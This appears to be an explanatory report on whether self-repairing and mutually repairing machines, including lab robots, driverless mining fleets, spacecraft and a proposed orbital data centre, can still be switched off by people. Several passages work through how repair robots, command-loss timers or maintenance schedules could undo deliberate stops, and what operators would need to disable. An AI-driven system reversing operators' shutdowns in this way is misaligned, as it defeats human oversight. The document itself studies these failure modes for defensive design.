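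That last figure is not realistic because it assumes a constant hazard, which Turyshev warns fits only the middle of a component's life. New and old parts fail more often, so the final cartridges would wear out much sooner. A radiation storm or a defective batch could also use up many spares at once, but robots that salvaged working parts from dead cartridges could make the stock last longer.

Withholding spares is therefore not a suitable way to stop the machines in an emergency. It also gives people little control over the order in which machines stop, so one that should run until the end, such as a cooling pump, might fail first. Its advantage is that no command has to reach the machines, which might be useful if every other method had failed.

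The repair ratio also depends on what disables the machines. Turyshev allows a robot 1 to 1.5 hours to replace a cartridge. Random failures come once every 365 hours on average, so the robot can replace cartridges roughly 240 to 365 times as fast as they fail, and failures alone will not wear the system down while it has spares. If operators disabled a cartridge every 10 minutes, the same robot working alone would have a repair ratio of only 0.11 to 0.17.

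A limited stock of spares also limits how long active operators need to stop the machines, provided the robots replace each disabled module with a new one instead of switching the old one back on. Software restarts have no such limit. With replacement, a group of four units with 21 spares can survive at most 24 disablings. If operators take an average of 10 minutes to disable each module, the 25th disabling comes after 250 minutes on average, however fast the robots work.

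### Cutting what the machines share

If the machines in the four-unit example shared one circuit breaker, as the basement pumps might, someone who took half an hour to reach it could stop them all about 400 times faster than the average for switching them off individually. The breaker would have to stay off, and the machines would have to be safe without power.

If each of the four units has its own breaker, the operators again have to take four separate actions. But if the peers can't close a breaker, the operators are still much better off than when the peers can reverse each shutdown. Opening all four breakers takes two hours at half an hour each, and no restart can undo the work.

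Repair robots have shared weaknesses too. Turyshev calculates that if four robots each work 95% of the time and any two are enough, the group can do critical repairs 99.95% of the time. He calls this figure optimistic because the robots share software, tool storage, rails and power. Operators who wanted to stop the repairers first could target any of these.

Some networks collapse before anyone has removed every part. *Enhancing resilience of interdependent networks by healing* (2013) simulates networks in which damage from an attack can spread between parts that depend on one another, while new links form to replace lost ones. A large cascade of failures eventually takes down the rest of the network unless this healing exceeds a critical level. Above that level, operators could no longer rely on a cascade to finish a shutdown, although a sudden collapse is rarely a safe way to stop.

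### What a designer should measure

The time one unit takes to restart is the easiest quantity to measure, but it can badly mislead. A designer needs to know:

- **The combined repair rate when many units are down.** A test should stop one unit, then several, then half the group, because parallel repair may appear only in the larger tests. It should record the shortest and longest times as well as the average.
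- **The rate at which people can really disable units.** This includes the time to notice the problem, find each machine and reach it. A drill would give a better figure than a manual.
- **Which units can restore which others.** The largest group that can rebuild itself deserves special attention.
- **How often units miss a stop command, and whether they miss it together.**
- **How many spares the machines can reach, and whether each repair uses one.**
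- **Which shared supplies people can cut, and whether the machines can restore them.**

Simulation can then combine the measured times without assuming that they are exponentially distributed, as Greenan and colleagues recommend for storage. The most useful result is the probability that the whole system halts within the time available. An average can hide a serious risk, even with no repair. If four units are disabled one after another and each takes 10 minutes on average, disabling all four takes 40 minutes on average. But if those times are exponentially distributed, there is a 15% chance that at least one unit is still running after an hour.

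## How far have robots got in repairing one another, in laboratories and in mines?

Robots have replaced each other's parts in a few laboratories, often with a person at the controls. No working mine appears to use robots that repair one another. But mines run fleets of large driverless machines, so mining companies and regulators have already had to work out how to stop a whole fleet and how to keep a halted truck from moving while someone stands in front of it.

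### Early repair robots and whether they were worth building

*Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2001) describes a robot that could remove and replace the modules of a similar robot while a person operated it by remote control on a test bed. The repairer resembled a small forklift with a black-and-white camera, and the other robot's modules had slots for its fork. A companion paper, *Toward a Team of Robots with Repair Capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2000), describes how the repairer used its camera to dock with its teammate without a driver. Davis, Sevimli and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair* that only some parts were replaceable and that the design didn't deal with the parts that move the robot.

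In *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, Bererton and Khosla (2002) compared the productivity of robot teams with and without the ability to repair one another. They calculated how much repair could increase productivity, but also found scenarios in which it probably wouldn't help.

In *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (2005), Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu criticised an earlier model of robot repair for ignoring that a robot has to put off its own work to help a teammate, and that the repair wears its own parts. They also objected that the model left out money. A team that does 25% more work for 75% more money, for example, pays 40% more for each unit of work.

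Stancliff and colleagues built a model that includes the wear. In their example, two robots must both be working after a six-day journey, with a probability of at least 99.999%. If one robot fails, the other replaces the failed module. With one spare module, the mission succeeds if every day passes without a failure, or if a failure happens on exactly one day and the repair works. Let *T* be the chance that a day passes without a failure, *F* the chance that one robot fails and the other survives, and *R* the chance that both are working after the repair. Over *D* days, the chance of success is:

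*T*ᴰ + *D* × *T*ᴰ⁻¹ × *F* × *R*

The cost of repair enters through *R*. Stancliff and colleagues assumed that each repair uses the repairer's wheels and computer for three hours and its arm for two, and any of these parts might fail in that time. They compared four teams:

| Team | Failed missions per million | Days of travel at the required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, no repair | 3,240 | 0 |
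| Two robots with parts that last about 300 times longer | 10 | 6 |
| Three robots, of which two must survive | 8 | 6 |
| Two robots that can repair each other, with one spare module | 6 | 8 |

With these figures, wear from repair work causes only about one of the six failures per million. Most of the others happen because something else breaks after the robots have used their only spare.

Sending a third robot makes a mission nearly as reliable as sending a spare module, but Stancliff and colleagues estimated that sending one to Mars would cost about $100 million, far more than sending a module. Their comparison favoured spare modules by assuming that the same spare could replace any module, whereas real robots would need a spare of each type. They still expected spare modules to be the better choice when transport is expensive. Repair also mattered more when the robots were initially less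 reliable.

### A robot that removes another robot's battery

At Johns Hopkins University, Davis and colleagues built a team of robots called Hex-DMR II. Each robot has a hexagonal hub with room for twelve modules. It needs seven to work and make repairs: three for driving, and one each for power, control, vision and handling other modules. The other five places can hold spares.

A repair has five steps:

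1. The repairer looks for coloured markers on top of the faulty robot and drives towards them.
2. It reads the barcode on the module in front of it. If this is the wrong module, it circles round to the next one.
3. It docks with the faulty module, unscrews it from the hub and backs away with it.
4. It puts the module down and fetches a working one, either a spare or one from another robot.
5. It returns, looks for a place with no barcode, pushes the new module in and turns the screw until the motor stalls.

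In the experiments, the robots started 61 centimetres apart. The repairer removed a power module without human control and, in a separate test, inserted one. Insertion was less reliable because the repairer had to line up the module it was carrying as well as itself. *Testbed for Robotic Team-Assisted Repair* (Sevimli, 2015) also demonstrates a complete replacement, but with a person operating the robots remotely.

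Davis and colleagues left diagnosis for later work, so the repairer needed the barcode of the faulty module before it started. However, their definition of a fault could lead such a team to undo a deliberate stop. They define a fault as any condition that leaves a robot unable to complete an assigned task, including a dead battery or a missing module. A robot that somebody had switched off would fit this definition, and so would one whose battery a technician had removed to keep it off. The insertion procedure searches for the kind of empty place that the removed battery would leave.

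One of Sevimli's requirements for robust team repair is that a repair shouldn't need any help from the robot being repaired. This is sensible, since a broken robot may not be able to help. But it also means that switching a robot off doesn't stop its teammates from working on it. If the team takes modules from other robots for repairs, it could even use parts from a working robot that somebody has switched off to keep the rest running.

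### Neighbours that supply a disabled module

Researchers at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, got a disabled robot module working again without replacing any part of it. *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* (Luterbacher, 2026) describes their experiment with Mori3, an origami-like robot made of four triangular modules. The researchers cut off the central module's battery power, sensing and wireless communication, which would normally have kept the other three from moving properly. Its neighbours supplied everything it had lost, and the robot walked towards a barrier and bent itself to pass underneath.

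The researchers found that sharing only one or two of these resources wasn't enough, because adding modules would still make a robot less reliable. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot has four modules, and each module's battery, sensors and radio each have a 95% chance of working. If the robot needs all twelve, it works 54% of the time. If the modules share power and communication but not sensing, the robot still needs all four sets of sensors, so it works at most 81% of the time. With eight modules, that falls to 66%. But if the modules share all three resources, and one working unit of each kind can serve the whole robot, it almost never fails, and adding modules makes it even more reliable. This exaggerates the benefit, because real modules couldn't all run for long on one battery.

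In this experiment, people created the fault by cutting off a module's power, which is also how an operator might try to switch it off. To keep the module off, the operator would have to disconnect it from its neighbours' power as well as its own, or block its motors. The researchers suggest extending the method to swarms of robots that dock with one another to exchange energy and information. A robot with its battery switched off might then start working again whenever another robot docked with it.

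### Robots that discard and pick up parts

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots at Columbia University that grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Each part is a motorised bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnetic connectors at both ends. A single bar can crawl, and six can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by crawling and toppling over. The tetrahedron can also pick up a seventh bar and use it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope.

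In one experiment, the tetrahedron replaced a "dead" walking stick. The bars are programmed to contract and let go when their batteries run low, so a dead part doesn't stay attached as useless weight. The robot latched on to a replacement bar, then dropped the old one, which rolled down the slope. It toppled twice to get into position to pick up the new bar, and was walking with it a little over six minutes after the start.

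If an operator could disable one bar a minute, a team that took this long over each repair would have a repair ratio of only about 0.16. A person controlled the bars with a keyboard in every physical experiment, so the real robot couldn't have competed with the operator without human help.

One robot also helped to assemble another. A tetrahedron on a raised platform lowered its walking stick through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of bars by one corner. The loose bars then moved together to form a second tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement produced three tetrahedrons in ten attempts. Operator mistakes, low batteries and poor Wi-Fi caused many of the failures.

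Wyder and colleagues call practical applications "distant but inevitable" because they doubt that human engineers will be able to maintain the growing number of robots. Their experiments give good reason to think applications are distant, but much less reason to think they are inevitable.

### Diagnosis, new parts and accidental damage

Swapping a module is often the easiest part of a repair to demonstrate, because researchers can choose the faulty module in advance and put a good one within reach. A team of robots working without human help would also have to find the fault.

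Davis and colleagues mention an earlier system, with four different modules held together by magnets, whose designers focused more on diagnosing faulty modules than on making them replaceable. In their theory of self-maintaining robots, Shi and Veres simplify the calculations by counting only the faults that a module can diagnose in itself. This choice could matter for shutdown, because a module that reports on itself could also report that somebody has switched it off, if it still has enough power to send a message. Its silence alone would not show the other modules whether it had failed or been switched off.

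These robots made no new parts and used only finished modules as replacements. The materials alone for each Columbia bar cost more than $200.

Wyder and colleagues came closest to testing accidental damage when they drove robots of three shapes off a 30-centimetre ledge and tried to put them back together after they broke apart. They succeeded at least once with each shape, but several attempts failed, in some cases because the bars rolled away down the slope. This was harder than swapping a chosen module because nobody could predict exactly where a robot would break apart. But they kept the drop low to avoid breaking the bars themselves, and a robot designed to exchange intact modules might not be able to fix a crushed connector or a bent frame.

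### What runs without drivers in a mine

Mining companies were already introducing driverless haul trucks, loaders, drill rigs and dozers into production in 2015, when Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum published its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. The code, which the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, still publishes, also lists some trains among the machines that can be automated. Operators supervise these fleets from control rooms at the mines and in Perth, the state capital, as AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reported in 2019.

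Loading a truck with an excavator has been harder to automate. After a driverless truck hit an excavator at Queensland's Goonyella coal mine, *Australia's Mining Monthly* explained that excavators still needed an operator in the cab because no manufacturer had successfully automated the job.

The Western Australian code treats maintenance as work for people. Machines can monitor their own condition and report faults, but under the code mines should plan how workers will safely inspect, service, calibrate and recover them. Mines also have to control access when someone brings fuel or water into a driverless area. The code dates from 2015, so someone may have tried using one mining machine to repair another since then. But if peer repair does reach the industry, it will have to fit safety rules written for repairs by people.

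### How people stop a driverless fleet

The first edition of ISO 17757 (ISO, 2017), a standard for driverless mining and earth-moving machines, requires a way to stop every machine from a safe distance, because somebody would have to get close to a moving truck to press an emergency-stop button on it.

If an operator supervises the machines remotely, the control system must have an "all-stop" that halts every driverless machine under that operator's control. Depending on its risk assessment, a mine may also need a separate "remote stop", a mobile device that halts all driverless machines within a certain range. For example, a surveyor working near a haul road might carry one so that she can stop the machines without calling the control room first.

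Neither command stops a truck immediately. The standard recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delays before the brakes engage. A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in each second of delay.

Either kind of stop puts the machine in what ISO calls a "halted state", in which all its motion has stopped and an operator has to act before it can move again. The second edition, ISO (2019), keeps the sections on both stops, and its list of main changes includes nothing about stopping. ISO confirmed that edition as current in 2024.

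A truck can also stop because it has lost contact with the control system. It may drive only while it keeps receiving a signal, so it stops even when an operator can't get a message through. The code of practice also asks designers to make the system shut down to a safe condition if parts of it fail.

Mines also keep people and driverless machines apart. ISO describes a designated operating zone where physical barriers or an electronic system control who and what may enter. Under the code, a mine should be able to isolate all or part of this area in an emergency and shut down the machines there. The rescue team has to know which controls it needs before going in, and may need an escort from someone who works with the machines.

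These boundaries can fail if people can't see what is in the control system. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart with a human driver. The truck was about to turn at an intersection that was in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, so the water cart's driver didn't know which way the truck would go. A record that a machine must stay halted could cause similar trouble if it appeared in the control room but not on the machine.

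Before somebody boards a machine, the control system can put it into "approach mode", in which it won't move unless someone on board takes action. ISO requires the machine to indicate that it is in this mode. Under the code, mines should also mark off a safe working area for maintenance, both physically and in the control system. As a further precaution, a crew can lock off the machine's energy supply.

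The code is stricter about unwanted movement than about unwanted stops. A mine must report a machine that fails to stop on command or starts moving before the all-clear, but not one that fails to start.

### Two trucks that stopped and then drove forward

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) shows that a machine that stops correctly may not stay stopped. When a trailer providing wireless coverage at a mine failed, two driverless trucks lost contact and stopped, as the mine's procedures intended. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks by hand. As they tried to board, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward, which could have seriously injured the operators.

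WorkSafe WA advises mines to clearly define the states in which people may safely approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable on the spot. It also advises them to assess the risks before letting anyone override safety controls. A mine could avoid the need to board trucks by moving them in other ways, such as by remote control.

After the Goonyella collision, Queensland's mine inspectorate also told mines to review their procedures for starting up after a communications outage. The chief inspector of coal mines said the incident involved no equipment defects. Working equipment can therefore still be dangerous during recovery, a job that a mine might want to give a service robot.

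### When a service robot recovers a halted truck

Suppose a mine buys a service robot that drives to stranded trucks, replaces failed electronic modules and sends the trucks back to work. A surveyor notices cracks in a haul road and uses her remote stop to halt a truck just before it reaches them. The truck's radio then fails. The service robot, which was out of range of her stop signal, finds the truck stationary and silent, replaces the radio and sends a start command.

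ISO's standard already requires an operator to intervene before a halted machine can move, which should keep the truck off the cracked road. It defines an operator as a person with control of the machine and responsibility for it, so the service robot may replace the radio but may not restart the truck.

The truck has to enforce this rule, though, and might not be able to. If the robot and the operator's console send the same start message, the truck can't distinguish between them. The truck might also store its halted state in a module that the robot replaces, and the new module could lack that information. Approach mode would protect against a start command sent by radio, but perhaps not against a robot whose arm can reach the onboard controls. A physical lock would keep the truck halted in all these cases if the robot couldn't open or bypass it.

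Suppose instead that the truck's radio had failed first and the truck had stopped because it lost contact. The surveyor then sees the cracks and presses her remote stop, but the command never reaches the truck. When the robot replaces the radio, the truck has no record of a command to stay put. ISO's restart rule appears in the sections on the all-stop and the remote stop, and the truck has registered neither. To be safe, the truck should wait for an operator after any loss of contact, even though this would sometimes leave it idle for no reason.

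The mine also has to be able to stop the service robot. An all-stop covers only the machines under one operator's control, so if a different company's control system runs the robot, the trucks might halt while the robot keeps trying to restart them. Under the code of practice, mines should consider the limitations of several driverless systems working close together. A mine with a service robot should put it under the same all-stop as the trucks it repairs, and test the robot and trucks together.

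### Proposals for mines on the Moon

Lunar mines are still only plans, but work in remote places like the Moon is among the main reasons for studying robots that repair one another. Bererton and Khosla hoped for largely self-sufficient robot colonies on distant planets, and Shi and Veres include moons and asteroids among the places where self-maintaining robots would be useful. Stancliff and colleagues' argument about the cost of transport to Mars would probably apply to the Moon too, since a spare module is much lighter than a spare robot.

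The stop for loss of contact would be harder to use in a lunar mine without people. A mine in Western Australia can send someone out to a stranded truck, but the lunar mine couldn't, so its designers would be tempted to let machines restart one another whenever contact failed. If they did, they would need a way for a machine to detect that someone on Earth had deliberately halted its neighbour, even if both machines lost contact with Earth immediately afterwards.

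## Can spacecraft that repair themselves or one another still be switched off?

Spacecraft engineers have long dealt with machines that lose contact and that nobody can visit, a problem a lunar mine would also face. Operators can usually switch off a spacecraft's equipment by radio. If the radio link fails, nobody can go and cut the power by hand, so engineers give spacecraft software to keep them running and restore contact. Today, spare units that take over from one another are nearly always inside the same spacecraft. Robots that maintain other robots in orbit exist only as plans, such as a 2026 design for an orbital data centre, a group of satellites that carries servers.

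### How a spacecraft protects itself

Engineers call this software fault protection. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes how it works in probes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL):

1. A monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage or a temperature, with a preset limit.
2. If the measurement stays beyond the limit long enough, the monitor requests a response. The delay keeps a momentary glitch from triggering one.
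3. The response carries out stored instructions, such as switching from a faulty unit to its backup.

JPL generally leaves a fault to people if they have time to deal with it, but often they don't. Radio signals from the Cassini probe at Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth, so if a valve had stuck open, the pressure in a fuel tank could have become catastrophic before anyone saw the first abnormal reading.

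Safe mode is a spacecraft's general-purpose response to a fault. It turns off non-essential equipment, cancels the commands the spacecraft was carrying out, points the craft so that it doesn't get too hot or cold, and switches to an antenna that needs less precise aim. NASA's *Fault Protection* gives three purposes for it: a safe state for the hardware, a link from Earth to the spacecraft, and a link back. A spacecraft in safe mode is still on. Cutting all its power would be dangerous, because its propellant could freeze and it could no longer turn its antenna towards Earth.

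The software disables most responses once they have taken their last action, so a false alarm can't make them repeat forever. The Xerox worm had no such limit, and it kept crashing computers all night. Operators can also disable a monitor or a response by changing a setting, which lets them turn off a repair before they stop the equipment it would restore.

JPL ranks completing a critical event, such as flying past a moon, above the safety of the spacecraft, because a probe may have only one chance at it. If a fault interrupts an ordinary sequence of commands, the sequence stays cancelled, but a critical sequence resumes once the fault response has finished. An operator who used safe mode to interrupt a critical sequence might therefore see it resume.

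### What happens when the ground goes silent

Many probes carry a command-loss timer. Cassini's timer usually counted down from several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software treated the lack of commands as a fault in the spacecraft's ability to receive them.

It then put Cassini into safe mode, pointed the main antenna at the Sun, which is never far from Earth as seen from Saturn, and waited 15 hours for a command. If no command came, it began swapping parts of the radio system for their backups and changing antennas, waiting five to seven hours after each group of changes so that people could try to get through. Finally it swapped the main computer for the spare. Unlike the other responses, this one would repeat without limit until a command arrived.

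Unlike a spacecraft, a driverless mining truck stops when it loses contact. A parked truck is usually harmless, and someone can drive out to fetch it. A spacecraft that shut itself down after a long silence might be lost for good because of a broken receiver, or even a faulty antenna on Earth.

However, operators can't end a mission like Cassini's just by breaking off contact, and the timer may even undo a deliberate shutdown. If they switch off a probe's transmitter for good and send nothing more, the timer runs out days later and the response sets up the links to and from Earth again, presumably turning the transmitter back on. Morgan lists a radio turned off by accident among the causes of lost contact. The software can't distinguish that from a radio turned off on purpose, so the operators would have to disable the response first.

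Some satellites must automatically stop transmitting if they go 72 hours without a verified reset signal from their operator's ground station. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a set of rules from the American communications regulator, imposes this requirement on certain low-orbit data satellites that share frequencies with government weather satellites.

The two approaches are compatible. After a long silence from the ground, a satellite could turn off its main transmitters to avoid interfering with other signals, and still cycle through its backup receivers so that people could regain control of it.

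### The satellite that kept transmitting for nine months

At 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat. According to NOAA (2010), the American agency that monitors space weather, a large magnetic disturbance 48 minutes earlier had sharply increased the levels of particles that can charge a satellite with static electricity. USGS's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* (2010) concludes that a charge probably built up on the satellite and upset or damaged its electronics when it discharged.

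Galaxy 15 could no longer respond to commands, but almost everything else still worked. It continued to relay cable television (SSPI, *Innovation in the Mitigation of Galaxy-15*, 2012). *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an "open microphone" because it would rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band.

This kept customers' service running while Intelsat moved a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, into place. But Galaxy 15 stayed on after it was replaced. It was drifting east along the crowded ring of satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and SpaceNews reported that it threatened to interfere with others in its path that used the same band. Intelsat worked to limit the interference with SES, a competitor whose satellites were the first and last that Galaxy 15 would pass.

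Intelsat sent the satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to try to recover it. It then sent a stronger series of signals meant to force a shutdown by making the power system malfunction, but the satellite kept transmitting.

The remaining option was to wait for Galaxy 15 to lose power. Spinning wheels kept the satellite pointed at the Earth and the Sun, but they needed periodic commands from the ground to keep them from reaching their limits. Without those commands, the satellite would eventually turn away from the Sun and lose power. Intelsat first expected the satellite to lose its pointing in late July or early August, but *Space Security 2011* (2011) records that the company repeatedly revised the date.

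The battery ran down on 23 December, 262 days after the failure. The loss of power reset the command unit, and the satellite began accepting commands again, as SatNews' *Intelsat… Control Gained Of Galaxy 15* (2011) reported. Intelsat immediately put it into safe mode, which silenced its communications equipment.

An Intelsat vice president blamed the firmware that handled commands and status reports, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. The recovery ruled out a hardware failure. *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* describes three software patches that Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital, prepared for satellites of this type, mainly to keep them responding to commands.

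The fault that made Galaxy 15 impossible to switch off needed only a restart. That happened when the satellite lost all power, which engineers work hard to prevent. The incident would have lasted longer if the satellite's wheels had worked longer without help from the ground. A command-loss timer like Cassini's might have shortened it to days by switching to a backup command unit, if the satellite had one and the discharge hadn't upset the timer as well. Software that keeps a spacecraft alive when it loses contact with the ground can also restore people's ability to switch it off.

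### Which kinds of stop the rules cover

The international Radio Regulations already required an off switch for Galaxy 15's transmitters. Provision No. 22.1, in *Space services* from the ITU (the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio), says that space stations must carry devices to ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand", meaning by remote command. *Cessation of emissions*, a 2003 ITU letter to member governments, warned that designers of some satellites might not be systematically including such devices.

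The American rule allows more methods and sets no deadline. Satellites must be able to stop transmitting by "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc.", as long as the method ensures that transmissions end. A dying battery did end Galaxy 15's transmissions, but too late to be of much use. FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* reproduces the earlier version, which has almost the same wording, and the FCC's 2026 rules extend the rule to ground stations. Under a stricter rule in eCFR's *Space station*, operators of amateur satellites must be able to end transmissions by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it.

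None of these provisions requires the off switch to work when the rest of the satellite's command system doesn't. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU 2019) goes further, calling it good engineering practice for this control to function independently of all other systems. An independent receiver whose only function was to cut power to Galaxy 15's transmitters might have prevented most of Intelsat's trouble with the satellite.

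The rules also cover only radio transmissions. A satellite could stop transmitting as ordered and still run its computers, fire its thrusters and send data to its neighbours by laser. Its operators might then know less about what it was doing, because its status reports would have stopped too.

Passivation, which makes a retired craft inert, stops much more. Guidelines on space debris call for it because leftover fuel or a charged battery can explode and scatter fragments. For retired hardware from an orbital data centre, Turyshev recommends discharging and isolating the batteries, making pressurised tanks and propellant systems inert, wiping the data, and sending everything in a closed container to burn up in the atmosphere or be disposed of in another approved way.

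| Measure | Radio | Other equipment | Meant to be reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending transmissions | Transmitters off | Not covered | Yes |
| Safe mode | Link to operators stays on | Non-essential equipment off | Yes |
| Passivation | Off | Off, with stored energy removed | No |

Passivation is too drastic for most emergencies, and it usually works only if the craft still accepts commands. A passivated satellite also looks broken, because its batteries are flat and it sends no signal, so a repair robot might recharge it unless a record showed that people had retired it.

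### What servicing missions have shown

Robots have serviced spacecraft in orbit for years, mostly with people directing them. Turyshev reviews what they had achieved by August 2026:

- Dextre, a robot outside the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras under the control of operators on Earth.
- In NASA's Robotic Refueling Mission, Dextre used special tools to cut insulation, work caps and valves, and practise steps towards transferring fluid.
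- Commercial craft called Mission Extension Vehicles have repeatedly docked with satellites in high orbit to extend their working lives.
- ADRAS-J closely inspected an object that had no equipment to help a visitor approach it.

Turyshev rates the readiness of docking, inspection and life extension at 7 to 9, on a scale where 9 means proven in use, but rates "robot repairing another service robot" at only 2 to 4. No mission has repaired a disabled maintenance robot in orbit or automatically exchanged hundreds of modules a year.

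Servicing can also make a satellite harder or easier to stop. If a life-extension craft had docked with Galaxy 15 and kept its panels facing the Sun, the battery would have stayed charged and the satellite might have kept transmitting for years. The same craft could also have ended the incident within days by turning the panels away from the Sun. That power over other people's satellites is a reason for caution. An article on Galaxy 15 in The Space Review argues that countries should develop and use servicing technology openly because it also has security uses.

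### Plans for data centres in orbit

The companies now planning orbital data centres mostly intend to replace satellites rather than repair them. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that their business plans treat the satellites as disposable because chips become obsolete in three to five years. American regulators want to make such projects easier. A statement accompanying the FCC's new rules in July 2026 named data centres among the things companies should be able to operate at large scale.

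Under those rules, the operator of a low-orbit system can generally replace satellites without asking permission again, up to the number in its licence. A group of disposable satellites can therefore also renew itself, but the replacements come from a factory and a launch pad on Earth, where people can stop them.

Turyshev thinks disposing of whole satellites makes sense for early demonstrations but becomes wasteful beyond a few megawatts. Replacing every satellite in a one-megawatt data centre every four years would mean launching 12.5 tonnes a year. Replacing only the computing cartridges would mean launching 1.25 tonnes a year, because the solar panels, radiators and frames could stay in orbit.

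His paper is a design study whose failure rates and repair times are planning assumptions, not flight measurements. He doesn't claim that orbital data centres would make money. But he describes repair and command in enough detail to show where a shutdown might fail.

The data centre would consist of ten working satellites, or nodes, of 100 kilowatts each, plus one in reserve. They would fly in a low orbit with nearly constant sunlight. Each node would have its own power, cooling and flight computers, so it could survive without the others. A separate service module would hold spare parts, and three or four robots would do the repairs.

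### Why most of the maintenance follows a calendar

The robots would perform 393 to 419 standard operations a year, more than one a day. About 70 would deal with parts that had failed or reached the end of their lives. The other 323 to 349 would be planned upgrades and replacements, including 140 storage modules and 50 computing cartridges.

The robot could therefore undo a deliberate stop even if nothing mistakes it for a fault. Suppose an operator permanently switches off a cartridge. It still comes up for replacement on its four-year schedule, and the standard procedure ends with the robot installing a new cartridge, testing it and returning it to service. Both the schedule and the software that looks for faults would have to take account of deliberate stops.

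The robots would also have plenty of spare time. Turyshev estimates 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year and about 3,500 productive hours from each robot, so four robots would spend only 4% to 5% of their available time on maintenance. The design needs the extra robots in case some break down, but in a dispute over whether the data centre should run, they could use their spare time to reverse what operators had done.

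Even so, physical replacement is slow enough that operators can still complete a shutdown. With all four robots working instead of one, the repair ratio in the earlier example would rise to about 0.44 to 0.67, still below 1. Switching a cartridge back on could be much faster than replacing it, and the repair times Turyshev gives don't protect operators against that.

Before removing a cartridge, a robot must move the cartridge's work elsewhere, cut its power and coolant, discharge its stored energy and confirm with independent sensors that it is safe. If any step fails, the cartridge must be left firmly held and electrically safe, so an urgent stop partway through a job should be fairly safe. But the repair procedure must not depend on uninterrupted contact with Earth, so cutting the radio link wouldn't halt it.

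The order in which equipment stops also matters. A cartridge that loses its coolant while running heats up by about 0.4°C a second, which would use up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. If a shutdown command stopped the coolant pumps before the processors, it could wreck the computers. The safe state for a node is its survival mode, which keeps the flight computers, communications, cooling and pointing running.

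### Robots that repair the repair robots

Turyshev wants different robots for different jobs. Machines like those that fetch tapes in an automated library would exchange cartridges. Fixed arms with six or seven joints would replace pumps, batteries and power equipment, while robots on rails would carry parts and inspect places the arms couldn't reach. Small free-flying craft would inspect the outside for damage.

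If a robot broke down, the others would work through several ways of recovering it:

1. Rails, sockets, winches and tow points would allow them to move it even if it had no power.
2. They could replace standard parts such as its joints, cameras and cables.
3. A second fixed arm could reach into the first one's working area.
4. Mobile robots could bring parts to the fixed arms, and the fixed arms could repair the mobile robots.
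5. A complete spare robot, or an equivalent set of modules, could take its place.
6. A visiting spacecraft could replace all the local robots.
7. Only if all of this failed would people go.

The first data centre would have handholds, labels that people can read, and ways to isolate its power, lasers and propulsion, so a visiting crew could shut it down by hand. But a crew would typically need weeks to get ready, so this couldn't serve as an emergency stop. Shutting it down by withholding new parts would take even longer.

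As with the Johns Hopkins robots, switching a robot off wouldn't stop the others from working on it, because the tow points would let them collect it even when it had no power.

### How many robots would operators have to disable?

Turyshev's figure of 99.95% for critical recovery work, which needs any two of the four robots, follows from each being available 95% of the time. If they fail independently, the work is impossible only when all four are out of action or exactly one is available. The chance that at least two are available is therefore:

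1 − 0.05⁴ − (4 × 0.95 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.9995

By this estimate, breakdowns would leave fewer than two of the four robots available for only about four hours a year. With three robots, the fraction of time that at least two are available would fall to about 0.993, below Turyshev's target of 0.9995.

Operators who want to prevent critical recovery have to leave no more than one robot available. How many they must disable depends on how many have already broken down:

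| Robots already out of action | Share of the time | More robots to disable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 3 |
| One | 17.1% | 2 |
| Two | 1.4% | 1 |
| Three or four | 0.05% | 0 |

People trying to shut the spacecraft down should usually plan on disabling three of the four robots. They would also have to keep the spare robot in storage and keep any visiting servicer away. One remaining robot might still exchange ordinary cartridges even if it couldn't do critical recovery, so stopping all maintenance would mean disabling all four.

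Operators could probably disable the robots faster than they could be repaired if they damaged or removed parts. Turyshev estimates that replacing a major robot unit or set of joints takes 8 to 20 hours, so operators who could disable a robot every 10 minutes would finish long before the first repair. But if they only sent each robot a command to switch off, another robot might be able to switch it back on the same way.

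A shared fault could disable all four robots at once, so Turyshev recommends different designs for critical recovery, along with mechanical aids that need no power. With different designs, though, people couldn't count on one weakness to stop all the robots. Each design would need its own working response to the same stop command, and each response would have to be tested separately.

### The safety network and the independent command path

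Turyshev separates three networks: one for customers' software, one for maintenance and one for spacecraft safety. Customers' software must have no route to the thrusters, high-voltage switches, robot controls or master cryptographic keys. Software that predicts failures may use machine learning, but it must not override fixed safety limits unless engineers have independently validated how it does so.

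Separating the networks should help with an urgent stop. A program running on a server couldn't block the stop command or order a robot to restart that server, and heavy traffic on the customers' network couldn't delay the operators. But the robots are on the maintenance network. Unless the safety network can also halt them and prevent the maintenance software from sending them back to work, operators might shut down the nodes and leave the robots running.

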